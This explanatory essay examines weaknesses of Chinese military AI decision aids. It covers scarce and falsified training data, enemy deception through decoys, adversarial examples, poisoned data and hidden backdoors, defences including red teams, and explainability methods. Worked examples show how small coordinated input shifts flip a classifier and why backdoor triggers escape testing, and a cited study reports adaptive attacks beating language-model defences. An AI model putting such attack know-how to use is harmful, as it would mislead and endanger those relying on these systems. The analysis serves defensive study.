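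Altering real recordings is a cheaper way to get more training examples. In data augmentation, engineers add noise to a radar recording, shift it or change its scale, and treat each version as a new example. Yang, Fu and Xu (2020), of the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, studied this in *Research on key technologies of basic hardware and software architecture of artificial intelligence* as one of the techniques for a platform to train, test and deploy military AI. Augmentation can make a network less sensitive to small disturbances, but turning 200 recordings into 10,000 does not add any new raids. If none of the original 200 included a particular kind of jamming, random noise is unlikely to imitate it.

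**Transfer learning** starts with a related task for which data are plentiful. Engineers might first train a network on millions of airliner tracks, then adjust its weights with 300 recordings of military aircraft. The network can learn from the airliner tracks how aircraft climb, turn and appear on radar. But airliners fly predictable routes and broadcast their identity, while a bomber crew may do neither. If the network learns from the first task that aircraft without a broadcast are rare, the later adjustment may not fully correct this. Sometimes the earlier training makes the final model worse, which specialists call negative transfer. Engineers can check for this by training a second network on the 300 military recordings alone and comparing the two.

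**Small-sample learning** covers several methods designed to learn from a handful of examples. One of Bresnick's sources for this idea is Zeng Zilin's study of American military AI. Bresnick mentions one version called Bayesian program learning, which treats each example as the product of a short program that includes some randomness. A handwritten letter, for instance, comes from a few pen strokes, and the software looks for the strokes that most probably produced it. Because the software is given this structure in advance, it can learn a new letter from even one example.

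The cost of this economy is that the answer depends heavily on prior assumptions. Suppose decoys make a certain sharp turn in 60 percent of flights and bombers in 10 percent, and that the engineers assume one aircraft in five is a decoy. When an aircraft makes the turn, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is a decoy:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

If the engineers instead assume that one aircraft in 20 is a decoy, the same turn gives a probability of 0.24. With a large set of wartime recordings, they could check which assumption was closer. With only three, whether the screen shows "decoy" or "bomber" depends largely on their guess. It is also much easier to describe the pen strokes in a letter than how an enemy staff plans a raid.

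Wei, Dong and Yu (2025), also cited by Wang and colleagues, proposed models with fewer parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). A smaller model has less capacity to memorise chance patterns in a small dataset, but it may also be too simple to detect the slight difference between a bomber and a good decoy.

**Knowledge graphs** store what people know as linked facts. One link might record that a certain bomber carries a certain missile, and another that this missile has a range of 300 kilometres. The aid can then work out that a bomber 500 kilometres from an airfield cannot yet attack it, without needing data from past raids. Staff can also read the facts and correct them, which they cannot do with a neural network's weights. But if the enemy fits the bomber with a new 600-kilometre missile, the aid will still conclude that the airfield is out of range until somebody updates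 the graph. Facts about equipment are also easier to collect than knowledge of how battles unfold, and most of the Chinese officers who would supply that knowledge have never fought a war.

**Self-play** needs no recordings. Two copies of a program fight each other in a simulation, and each learns from its wins and losses, as AlphaGo did in Go. Two proposals in the surveys point in this direction. Yong, Li and Dong suggested combining learning algorithms with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Li and colleagues suggested using "parallel systems" to improve algorithms for unfamiliar environments. In Chinese control research, the term usually means running a software counterpart alongside the real system so that engineers can try many variations without changing the equipment.

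Self-play can find plans that no officer has thought of, but it can also find mistakes in the simulator. If the designers let a missile launcher reload in two minutes when crews need 20, the winning program may rely on firing a second salvo almost at once. The program also practices only against copies of itself, and a human enemy may accept losses or take risks that the copies never did.

Whichever method engineers choose, they have to test the result on real recordings not used in training. If they have only 300, setting aside 100 removes a third of their training data, and the test will still be too small to show how the aid handles rare tricks. Wang and colleagues consider real deployment, in exercises or in combat, the best source of data, so they advise outsiders to watch PLA exercises for signs of progress.

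### Fear of punishment and false reports

More exercises would help only if units reported honestly on them. Jaehwan Lim, an international relations scholar at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that the purges of senior officers and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust his army's competence. In January 2026, China's Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. In September, the Politburo expelled both men from the Party and the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

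According to a summary of his article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Lim thinks this harms AI because officers who fear punishment may exaggerate their units' readiness, and software meant to make up for human errors will then use the false figures. Its output may make those figures look like automatically confirmed assessments.

If a unit has 30 missile launchers, of which 21 work, but its commander reports 27 as ready, a decision aid will rate the unit suitable for a plan that needs 24, although it is three short. The aid's calculation is correct for the number it was given, and a clear explanation of it would not help the commander at headquarters, because the explanation would list the 27 ready launchers as a fact. If engineers later train a model on several years of such reports, it will also learn to overestimate units in general.

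According to UNIAN, Lim found that the Chinese military press often writes about the risks of distorted, incomplete or falsified data but almost never connects them with the purges. This coverage supports the claim that the PLA knows false data can harm its systems, but the claim that fear of the purges produces false data is Lim's inference. He also mentions a prediction by another analyst, Rob Pierce, that fear of visible failure will lead to scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports, though this is not evidence that it has already happened.

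Lim's method also limits what his findings can show. He searched PLA Daily for combinations of Chinese keywords, including some about fabricated data, to count how often the newspaper raised a theme. But a newspaper might print more about false data because units falsify more, because inspectors have started to look for it, or because AI has made data a fashionable subject. Lim is similarly careful about the newspaper's silence on the purges, which he treats as a sign of what the institution allows itself to say, not as proof that it has missed the problem.

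Fear should also affect some kinds of data more than others. A commander can easily inflate a readiness report or the score he gives his own troops, but he would find it much harder to alter thousands of radar recordings that a machine stores automatically. A model that identifies aircraft from such recordings is therefore less exposed to falsified data than one that plans operations from units' reports about themselves. Scripted exercises can still spoil the recordings without anyone falsifying them. If the attackers always arrive from the agreed direction at the agreed time, the radar will record them accurately, but the model will be trained on an enemy that follows the script.

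Purges also may not make reports less honest overall. An officer may hide a broken launcher because he fears blame for it, or report it because he fears what inspectors will do if they find it later. Which fear is stronger probably depends on how often inspectors check and whether they punish officers for the fault or for hiding it. Testing this would require comparing readiness reports with the results of surprise inspections, before and after the purges, but outsiders have access to neither the reports nor the results.

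## Enemy deception of AI systems

A shortage of data weakens a decision aid, and an enemy can also deliberately feed it false data. Zeng Zilin and Li Fangwen discuss this danger in *The Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of the "Fog of War"*, which the state news agency Xinhua published on 27 December 2024. (Zeng has the same name as the author of the study of American military AI that Bresnick cites.) The fog of war is the uncertainty in which commanders make decisions, an image usually traced to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. According to Wang and colleagues, Zeng and Li expect AI to change the nature of this fog rather than remove it. An enemy could use fake signals, maps and videos to deceive the PLA's AI systems, creating a new kind of fog.

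### From missing reports to false ones

Each kind of fake would mislead the air-defence headquarters differently. A transmitter on a small drone could imitate a bomber's radar and add a false track. A doctored digital map could put the port's fuel tanks on the wrong side of the harbour, so the plans simulated by the software would defend an empty quay. A fabricated video of bombers taking off could reach the staff through social media.

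Fake reports are most dangerous when they agree. Suppose the staff put the chance of a raid on an airfield at 20 percent, and each of three reports is four times as likely to appear if a raid is coming as if it is not. An aid that treats the reports as independent will raise the probability to 94 percent. But if one enemy team produced all three, together they should count for no more than a single report, which would raise the probability to at most 50 percent. In the traditional fog of war, a commander with no reports would know that she lacked information, but here the aid shows her near certainty based on fake ones.

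Other Chinese military writers are more hopeful. In a 2026 commentary in PLA Daily, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng argued that the main problem in intelligentized war is too much information, and that algorithms can judge how reliable and timely each item is and remove the noise. The commander would then receive a cleaned and ranked product instead of raw data. They expect the algorithms to use unusual deviations as one of their clues. That works against clutter, but a competent deceiver makes the false report look normal, and the first sign of a real surprise attack may look odd.

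Filters also let some decoys through and discard some genuine targets. Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of decoys but discards 5 percent of genuine bombers. If eight bombers are coming and the errors are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that it discards at least one. Zhang and Meng also want the updated picture copied to every part of the force, so that units can keep fighting if they lose their headquarters. That is an advantage, but copying would spread a false track as quickly as a true one.

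PLA Daily has published differing views on the matter. Another of its commentaries, which People's Daily Online republished in 2026, accepted that technology has made the battlefield more transparent, but argued that uncertainty persists in every link of the chain of command, where it is now harder to see. This is close to Zeng and Li's position.

Western writers reached similar conclusions earlier or at about the same time. In *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, Hughes (2020) warned that AI might make the fog of war worse. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, Kunertova and Herzog (2024) drew on Russia's war on Ukraine.

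The Chinese worry carries some weight because the PLA also plans to deceive other armies' AI. Defense One describes a PLA concept of "counter-AI warfare" that targets data, algorithms and computing power. A PLA Daily article set out the concept in May 2025 and recommended attacking all three at once. Wang and colleagues cite what appears to be the same article, by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie of the PLA Army Engineering University, as evidence that PLA researchers fear attacks on their own computing centres and power plants. Both readings can be right, since officers who study how to attack an enemy's software will notice that their own runs on the same principles.

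### Four routes to a wrong recommendation

An enemy can interfere with a decision aid at different stages, and the commander's chance of noticing depends on which one.

| Route | Stage at which it acts | What the commander would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The sensors, during the battle | An ordinary track with a confident but wrong label |
| Adversarial example | The model that labels the tracks, during the battle | A wrong label that may conflict with another sensor or a pilot's report |
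| Poisoned training data | Training, perhaps months earlier | Repeated mistakes about one type of aircraft or one situation |
| Backdoor or intrusion | Training, delivery or an update for a backdoor; any stage for an intruder | Normal behaviour until a chosen moment, or tracks and plans that change without a reason |

A decoy imitates a real object or signal. The sensor measures it correctly, so checking the equipment will not reveal the problem. In the night exercise at Zhurihe, the Red commander used dummy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops to fool the Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, according to Defense One. The Blue Force wasted ammunition and gave away its own positions by firing, and more than half its fire units had been destroyed by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. An air-defence commander who launches at decoys likewise risks using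 up missiles and showing the enemy where her launchers are.

Deception can also make an aid report threats that don't exist. Bresnick found that Chinese experts worry about untrustworthy AI targeting friendly forces and killing civilians. If an enemy could make returning Chinese fighters look like hostile bombers, Chinese forces might shoot down their own aircraft.

Attacks on computing power are easier to notice because the screen slows down or goes blank. Defense One describes "soft-kill" attacks that flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up computers. Comparing every pair of the air-defence aid's 31 reports would take 465 comparisons, while 3,100 reports would take about 4.8 million. Well-designed software avoids most of these comparisons, but a flood of false contacts could still use up much of the commander's four minutes.

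### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why slight changes can be enough:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀

Here the inputs *x* are 1,000 radar measurements, scaled so that most lie between −1 and 1. Each weight *w* is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a higher score means the aircraft is more likely to be a bomber. To lower the score, an enemy would reduce every measurement with a positive weight by 0.1 and raise every one with a negative weight by 0.1. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 shifts lower it by 1.0.

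A standard formula turns the score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). The 82 percent in the air-raid example corresponds to a score of 1.52. Shifts of 0.1 in the measurements lower the score by 1.0 and reduce the probability to 63 percent. Shifts of 0.2 reduce it to 38 percent, which changes the label from "bomber" to "fighter" even though no measurement has moved by more than a tenth of its usual range.

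Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because most of the changes cancel out. If each measurement moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.03 (√1,000 × 0.001), which would move the 82 percent by about half a percentage point. Engineers who test an aid by adding random noise may therefore wrongly conclude that it is robust. The deliberate change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random change grows only with the square root of that number, so a model that takes in more measurements can be easier to fool.

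Many neural networks behave almost like a linear model over a small range of inputs, although they are not linear overall, and this is one common explanation of why such attacks work on them. The figures would differ for a real network, and training can make it less sensitive.

### Why physical sensors make the attack harder

The calculation assumes the enemy can set each of the 1,000 numbers separately, but an aircraft crew can only change what the radar receives, for example with a coating or a transmitter. If that affects 100 of the measurements, the score falls by 0.1 instead of 1.0. The effect also varies with the aircraft's angle and distance and with the weather. If 60 of those 100 measurements move in the intended direction and 40 move the other way, the score falls by 0.02.

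The enemy has other difficulties. He probably doesn't know the model's weights, although an attack designed on one model sometimes works on another. The aid also observes the aircraft many times as it approaches, so a trick has to keep working as the angle changes. And a change that fools the radar may not fool a heat sensor or a pilot looking out of the window.

Researchers usually limit an adversarial example to changes that a person would overlook, but an enemy in the physical world does not have to. Nobody at the headquarters inspects radar echoes by hand during a raid, so the enemy can change a few measurements by a large amount. Shifting 100 measurements by 2.0 each in the right direction lowers the score by 2.0, the same as shifting all 1,000 by 0.2. An adversarial example of this kind is much like an old-fashioned decoy. Such crude imitations are probably the greater danger to a decision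 aid that depends on radar and cameras, because they require less knowledge of the model.

An intruder inside the data link can alter the numbers after the sensor has measured them, so most of the physical obstacles disappear and the original calculation applies. The commander might notice the change only if the radar site kept its own record and somebody compared it with the screen at headquarters.

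### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. In the simplest case, it just makes the model worse. If an enemy relabeled some recordings of one bomber as airliners, the aid would repeatedly mistake that bomber for an airliner, and anyone keeping a good log of its errors would eventually notice the pattern.

An enemy might be able to deceive a PLA model without access to the PLA's computers. A foreign air force that expects Chinese engineers to record its flights near China could use misleading emissions in peacetime and switch them off in war. The recordings would be accurate, but a model trained on them would learn the wrong signature for wartime.

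A backdoor is a hidden fault that a particular trigger sets off. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* describes the usual case, in which an attacker adds a pattern to a small part of the training data and changes the labels of those examples. The model learns to associate the pattern with the wrong label but works normally on inputs without it. This is a form of data poisoning, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with a finished model.

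Ordinary testing is a poor defence against a backdoor. Suppose engineers test the air-defence aid on 2,000 clean recordings, and the trigger is a pattern that occurs by chance in one recording out of a million. There is only a 0.2 percent chance that the test set contains the trigger, so the aid could score 96 percent with or without the backdoor. The commander might use the aid for years and come to trust it, with good reason as far as she could tell, before the enemy used the trigger in its most important raid.

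Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the PLA Army Engineering University, review the problem from a software engineering viewpoint in *Overview of Backdoor Attacks and Detection in Intelligent Software*. They point out that an attacker can use hidden functions to steal data as well as to control the software. A backdoor in a decision aid might therefore send its ranking of plans to the enemy without changing the ranking.

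Sharing the work of training gives an enemy another way to deceive an AI system. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. This might appeal to a military whose units cannot easily share recordings. But in *Survey of Backdoor Attack and Defense Algorithms Based on Federated Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warn that the server has no way to check how each participant arrived at its changes. If ten air bases trained a decision aid this way and an enemy had compromised one of them, headquarters would have no recordings from that base to inspect for signs of the attack.

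### Defences that Chinese authors propose

Wang and colleagues report that Xie Tian and co-authors at the PLA Army Research Institute developed a framework in 2024 for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. The paper's title, *Research on Evaluation Methods and Architecture for Artificial Intelligence Backdoor Defense*, suggests a narrower focus on evaluating defences against backdoors. A system could do well in such an evaluation and still misidentify an inflatable decoy. Wang and colleagues describe the framework in one sentence and give no grades for particular systems. Their account is evidence that the army's researchers take backdoors seriously, but weaker evidence that they have found or removed any.

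Evaluators generally judge a backdoor defence by how often the trigger still works afterwards and how accurate the model remains on ordinary inputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), writing in a general computing journal, say existing defences tend to lower accuracy because they remove parts of the network in one go or retrain all of it. They propose retraining only the neurons (the small units that make up the network) that behave abnormally. Their method continues checking the neurons during the repair and skips those that contribute little to it.

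The loss of accuracy matters because most models probably have no backdoor. Suppose cleaning a model causes 30 extra errors in every 1,000 tracks, while an active backdoor would cause 600. If every error counts equally, cleaning is worthwhile only if there is more than a 5 percent chance that the enemy has planted a backdoor and will use it. If errors during a raid do far more harm than errors on a quiet night, a much smaller chance would justify cleaning. Targeted repair is meant to reduce the extra errors that cleaning causes, which would make it reasonable to clean models on weaker suspicion.

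Language models need different checks. *Detection and Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models*, whose authors include researchers at Beijing Institute of Technology and the Information Engineering University, proposes looking for repeated patterns in the input. It argues that existing methods have trouble identifying complex and well-hidden triggers, especially in large and varied datasets. A staff that used a language model to summarise thousands of messages would have a dataset like this.

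Other proposals deal with intruders and false signals. Wang and colleagues cite work that uses deep learning to detect malicious code, and their references include a 2025 method for detecting false satellite-navigation signals. Defense One mentions a 2024 study of how an unmanned underwater vehicle could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Each of these addresses a different problem, and none would help much if the fault lay in training data that the developers already trusted.

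Training crews is a cheaper defence. Defense One reports that in August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese companies also sell practice material, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and simulators that replay hostile radar signals. The firm RealAI offers a software tool that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model and measures how well the model handles them. Defense One notes that such products can also help improve attacks on other countries' systems. The product descriptions come from the sellers, however, and training against Chinese decoys prepares PLA units less well for American ones.

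### American programmes and adaptive attackers

The United States has studied the same threat for years. DARPA announced the GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) programme in 2019, and it has since ended. Its researchers produced public tools for testing models against attacks, and photographs of printed patches meant to fool object-recognition software. The photographs were useful because they included some of the changes in angle, distance and light that make physical attacks harder. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, worked on backdoors in a separate programme, TrojAI. Defense One lists both programmes among the building blocks of an American response to Chinese counter-AI warfare, and recommends protecting the origin of data and keeping a safe fallback for when a model fails.

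SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), DARPA's successor to GARD, is closer to operations. It aims to build a red team that attacks its own side's battlefield AI to find weaknesses. A model that resists altered images in a laboratory may still fail when an opponent combines decoys, jamming and an intrusion. Such a combined attack resembles the Chinese recommendation to attack data, algorithms and computing power together.

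A red team also helps because the inventors of many published defences test them against attacks designed before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. These defences were meant to stop hostile instructions, so the percentages do not apply to radar or to backdoors, but the same objection applies to any defence with a fixed rule. If a defence looks for repeated patterns, for instance, an enemy who knows about it will try to find a trigger that does not repeat.

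## Explaining a model's advice: two Chinese designs for air defence and air combat

A commander who could see why an aid labelled a track "bomber" might catch some of these deceptions in time. Several Chinese authors complain that current models do not let commanders see such reasons. Bresnick cites Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang as worrying that people will not trust recommendations nobody can explain. Jiang Guangshun, Wang Fang and Ren Yunlong, writing about air and missile defence, also found current algorithms too hard to explain and expected explainability to become a focus of AI development.

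The stakes are highest in nuclear forces. Chen Xinzhong, Cao Gang and Guo Xiaohong argued in *Command Information System and Technology* in 2022 that AI algorithms have poor explainability and would be risky in nuclear command or early warning. Bresnick cites Han Hongtao, writing in *National Defense Technology*, for the same view. Early warning is especially hard because attacks are so rare. If an attack comes on one night in a million, and a system that never misses one also raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000, about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. The officer on duty therefore needs to know what set off the alarm. Chen's article is about American and Russian forces and does not discuss faults in a Chinese warning system.

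Two papers in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a Chinese aerospace journal, try to solve the problem by adding explanations to a neural network. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One is about air defence, and its three authors work at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The other is about crewed and uncrewed aircraft fighting together. Four of its five authors work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and the fifth at the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering, the second most frequent affiliation in Bresnick's count. A civilian ministry runs both universities, although they have long done weapons research. China's National Natural Science Foundation, which is also civilian, funded both papers. The papers show what defence academics are working on, but neither is evidence that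 a PLA unit uses the result.

### How the air-defence network learns

Liu, Yang and Huang (2025), in *Optimizing air and missile defense strategies with explainable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, start from a deep Q-network. This is a neural network that estimates, for each action available in a situation, how much reward will follow in the long run. Its estimates are poor at first. It plays through many simulated raids, and after each action the training software computes a better figure for that action:

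target = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the network's estimate for the best next action *a*′. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, firing a missile might score −1 and destroying a bomber +10. After firing, the network rates its best next action at 8. With *γ* at 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If the network had rated the shot at 5, the software adjusts the weights so that the rating moves up towards 6.2. Over thousands of raids, the ratings of early shots come to reflect hits that happen much later. But the network can show a commander only the ratings, say 6.2 for one target and 5.9 for another, with no reason for the difference.

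Air defence makes this kind of learning slow because a missile may take a minute to reach its target, so the reward arrives long after the decision. Deep Q-networks usually store past steps in a memory and train on random samples from it. Liu and colleagues use several memories with a decay over time, and they say this makes training steadier and makes better use of each sample. They also use a "dueling" network, which estimates the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action. When the situation is hopeless, every action has a low rating, and a dueling network can learn this once instead of separately for each missile.

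Chinese researchers had already applied the basic technique to missile defence. In *融合多属性决策和深度Q值网络的反导火力分配方法*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2022) used a deep Q-network to assign interceptors. They gave it a reward that combined the result of each shot with that of the whole defence, and sampled its memory so that it was equally likely to train on each type of target. One member of the team worked at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, a state rocket developer.

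### Ranking targets before assigning interceptors

The number of possible fire plans grows exponentially with the number of targets. If a defender can leave each of 40 targets alone or assign it to one of five launchers, there are 6⁴⁰ possible plans, roughly a 1 followed by 31 zeros. If one part of the system first picks the five most important targets and another part plans only for those, there are 6⁵, or 7,776. Liu and colleagues split the work similarly, with an upper level that ranks the targets and a lower level that assigns interceptors.

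The split also gives a commander something to read. Liu and colleagues print the top five targets and the assignments at six moments of a raid. This is the list at time 22:

| Rank | Target | Distance | Interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T33, drone | 70 | SR1 |
| 2 | T40, drone | 74 | SR2 |
| 3 | T41, drone | 78 | none |
| 4 | T24, cruise missile | 63 | LR1 |
| 5 | T32, cruise missile | 72 | MR1 |

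The distances are probably in kilometres, and SR, MR and LR presumably stand for short, medium and long range. A commander would want to know why three drones rank above a cruise missile that is closer than any of them. Speed may be part of the reason, since drone T41 came 26 units closer between times 14 and 24, while cruise missile T34 came only 13 closer. Most real cruise missiles are faster than most drones, so either the missile took a detour or the simulation used odd assumptions. Either would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the ranking.

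The ranking also explains only part of what the system does. At time 22, T41 ranks third but gets no interceptor, while a medium-range one goes to T38, which is not among the five ranked targets. Over the six moments, 11 of the 30 assignments go to targets that are not on the current list. There may be good reasons for this, such as range limits or missiles already in flight, but the ranking doesn't show them because they lie in the lower level.

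A readable list at least lets people notice oddities like these, which nobody would have spotted in the network's weights. Each of the five listed targets is at exactly the same distance at time 4 as at time 2, although two of them are cruise missiles, which cannot hover. That may be a copying error or a delay in updating the picture.

### Grad-CAM and LIME

To explain the network's choices, Liu and colleagues add a module that combines two standard techniques. Grad-CAM looks inside the network. It was designed for image recognition, where the network's later layers produce feature maps, grids that show where in the picture it has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for the chosen action would change if each map became slightly stronger, and uses the average change as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

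heat map = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …)

where *A* is a feature map and *α* its weight.

Suppose one map responds to fast, low contacts and has a weight of 0.6, while another responds to slow contacts and has a weight of −0.2. A northern sector where the maps read 2 and 1 scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and lights up on the display. A southern sector where they read 0.5 and 3 scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and stays dark. The staff can see that the network is reacting to the northern sector, but not whether it is right to do so, and the dark southern sector may hold evidence against the decision. *Gradient-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretation Methods* describes a related Chinese method that keeps the negative evidence and presents it as a reverse explanation of the decision.

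LIME treats the network as a black box. It makes several hundred variants of the current situation, for instance with a target slightly nearer, faster or fainter on radar, and runs each through the network. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the variants closest to the real situation most. For a target with a priority of 0.62, the fitted formula might be

priority ≈ 0.62 − 0.01 × (extra kilometres) + 0.002 × (extra metres per second)

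An officer can see from this that the priority would rise by about 0.1 if the target were ten kilometres closer. The formula holds only near the present situation. At half the distance, speed may matter much more.

*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) applied a modified version of LIME to a related task, explaining how a trained program divided a radar's time among targets. For each target, the most important input was its own tracking cost in the previous time slot. The other targets' tracking costs also mattered, which suggests that the program weighed targets against each other. This would reassure an engineer, because a scheduler with limited time should make such comparisons.

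Liu and colleagues also feed the explanation signals back into training. One way to do this is to deduct points whenever the heat map highlights empty sky. In *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similar loop for a drone in air combat. They worked out the apparent aim of the drone's actions at each stage, then changed the reward and the training strategy accordingly.

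Feedback of this kind can teach a network to rely on sensible inputs, but it can also make the explanations less useful as a check. If training penalises a network when its explanations show reliance on the time of day, the network may stop using it, or it may get the same information from air temperature, which the penalty does not cover. The explanations will look better in both cases, so engineers who use them in training should judge the finished model with a different method.

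### The comparison with six other methods

Liu and colleagues compared their design with six alternatives. Three were learning methods: an ordinary deep Q-network, deep deterministic policy gradient and proximal policy optimization. The others were conventional planning methods. Rolling-horizon mixed-integer programming repeatedly solves an exact planning problem for a short period ahead. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, combines plans to make new ones and keeps those with the best trade-offs. Adaptive large neighbourhood search repeatedly breaks up part of a plan and rebuilds it.

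Liu and colleagues report that their design did better than all six in number of interceptions, ammunition use and the timing of shots at high-value targets. Including conventional planners makes this a stronger test than comparing the design only with other neural networks, but the designers ran the test themselves and no independent group has confirmed the result.

None of those three measures evaluates the explanations. The design differs from an ordinary deep Q-network in its two levels, memories, dueling structure and explanation module, so its lead over that network could come from any of them. Training the same design without the module and comparing the two would show what the module contributes. Even if the module improved interception, its heat maps could still mislead a commander. Liu and colleagues describe the output as transparent justification for command staff, a claim about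 people that a comparison of algorithms cannot test.

### Key moments in an air battle

The paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University, *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is meant to help a pilot understand why an accompanying drone acts as it does. A drone makes too many small decisions to explain them all, so Xiong and colleagues first look for the most important moments. They define ten manoeuvres by changes in speed, heading and height. In a climb, for example, speed falls, height increases and heading stays the same. In a half loop, speed also falls and height increases, but the heading changes abruptly.

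Xiong and colleagues then use a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates the probability of something hidden as new observations arrive, to find the key decision points in a flight path. The hidden thing here is the drone's intention. If the model gives a 70 percent probability that the drone is attacking, and intentions change in one step out of ten, the probability before the next observation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The drone then makes a half loop. If drones do this in 10 percent of steps when attacking and 40 percent when evading, the new probability of an attack is

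(0.66 × 0.1) / (0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33

A fall from 70 to 33 percent marks a moment that deserves an explanation. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

The "intention" shown to the pilot is a label, such as "attack" or "evade", that a second model infers from how the drone flies, as a human observer might. The drone's own network contains no such labels. If the designers have listed only four possible intentions and the drone is doing something else, the pilot will see the nearest of the four, perhaps with a high probability next to it.

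### Dividing the credit among inputs

At the key moments, Xiong and colleagues use Shapley values to calculate how much each input contributed to the decision. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team fairly among its members. The share of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of inputs, *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it has only the inputs in the set *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. In plain terms, the inputs arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the change it makes, and the formula averages this over every possible order of arrival.

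For example, a network might score a turn towards the enemy from two inputs, range and speed. The score is 0 with neither input, 0.3 with range alone, 0.2 with speed alone, and 0.9 with both. Range adds 0.3 if it is included first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it is included second, so its average contribution is 0.5. Speed adds 0.2 if it is first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it is second, an average of 0.4. The two averages add up to the full score of 0.9.

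Removing an input can lower the score by more than that input's share, which a pilot reading the shares may not realise. Range has a share of 0.5, but without it the score would fall by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2. Without speed, the score would fall by 0.6. The two losses add up to 1.3, more than the whole score, because 0.4 of the score depends on having both inputs and so counts in both losses.

Calculating the shares also poses two practical difficulties. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. A network also cannot run with an input missing, so the software substitutes a value, often taken from a set of background examples. The choice of background can change the result. If a score rises by 0.002 for each metre per second, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second gets a speed share of 0.1 against a background of aircraft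 flying at 200, but 0.4 against a background of drones flying at 50.

Xiong and colleagues also rebuilt the network's set of inputs. They report that the drone kept its performance and became easier to interpret. They checked their explanations with ablation, changing or removing inputs in simulated flights. If removing an input with a large share does not affect the drone's behaviour, something is wrong with the explanation.

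However, ablation can miss inputs that matter only in rare conditions. For example, jamming might occur in 2 percent of the simulated fights, and losing an input that warns of it might lower the success rate in those fights by 30 percentage points. Removing that input would lower the overall success rate by only 0.6 points, which is probably too little to detect in 1,000 simulations. The designers might then drop the input as unimportant. In a war with jamming in half the fights, its absence would lower the success rate by 15 points.

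### The limits of after-the-fact explanation

An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the model's output. Grad-CAM, LIME and Shapley values each simplify the model, so their explanations can sound reasonable and still be wrong. Engineers can test an explanation by removing the inputs it ranks as most important and seeing whether the output changes more than when they remove inputs at random. They can also scramble the network's weights, which should change the explanation. If the heat map still highlights the same aircraft, it probably reflected the radar picture rather than what the network had learned.

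Chinese researchers know about this problem. In seminar slides titled *DNN中的理论可解释性* (roughly, "Theoretical explainability in deep neural networks"), Duan (2024) lists military use among the fields that need reliable answers. Duan complains that explanations expressed in human concepts can each make sense alone but cannot confirm one another.

Explanations can also be unstable. LIME picks its variants at random, so for the same network and raid, one run may rank distance first and speed second, and the next may reverse them. Some variants are also impossible, such as an aircraft with a small drone's radar echo and a missile's speed. The network was never trained on such cases, so its output for them means little. In *Research on Explainability Methods for Unmanned Combat Decision-Making Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined LIME with a generative adversarial network, in which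 one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They report that this makes LIME more stable, presumably because the variants look more like real situations. Their work suggests that ordinary LIME was not stable enough for their combat model, but it does not show how large the problem was for Liu and colleagues.

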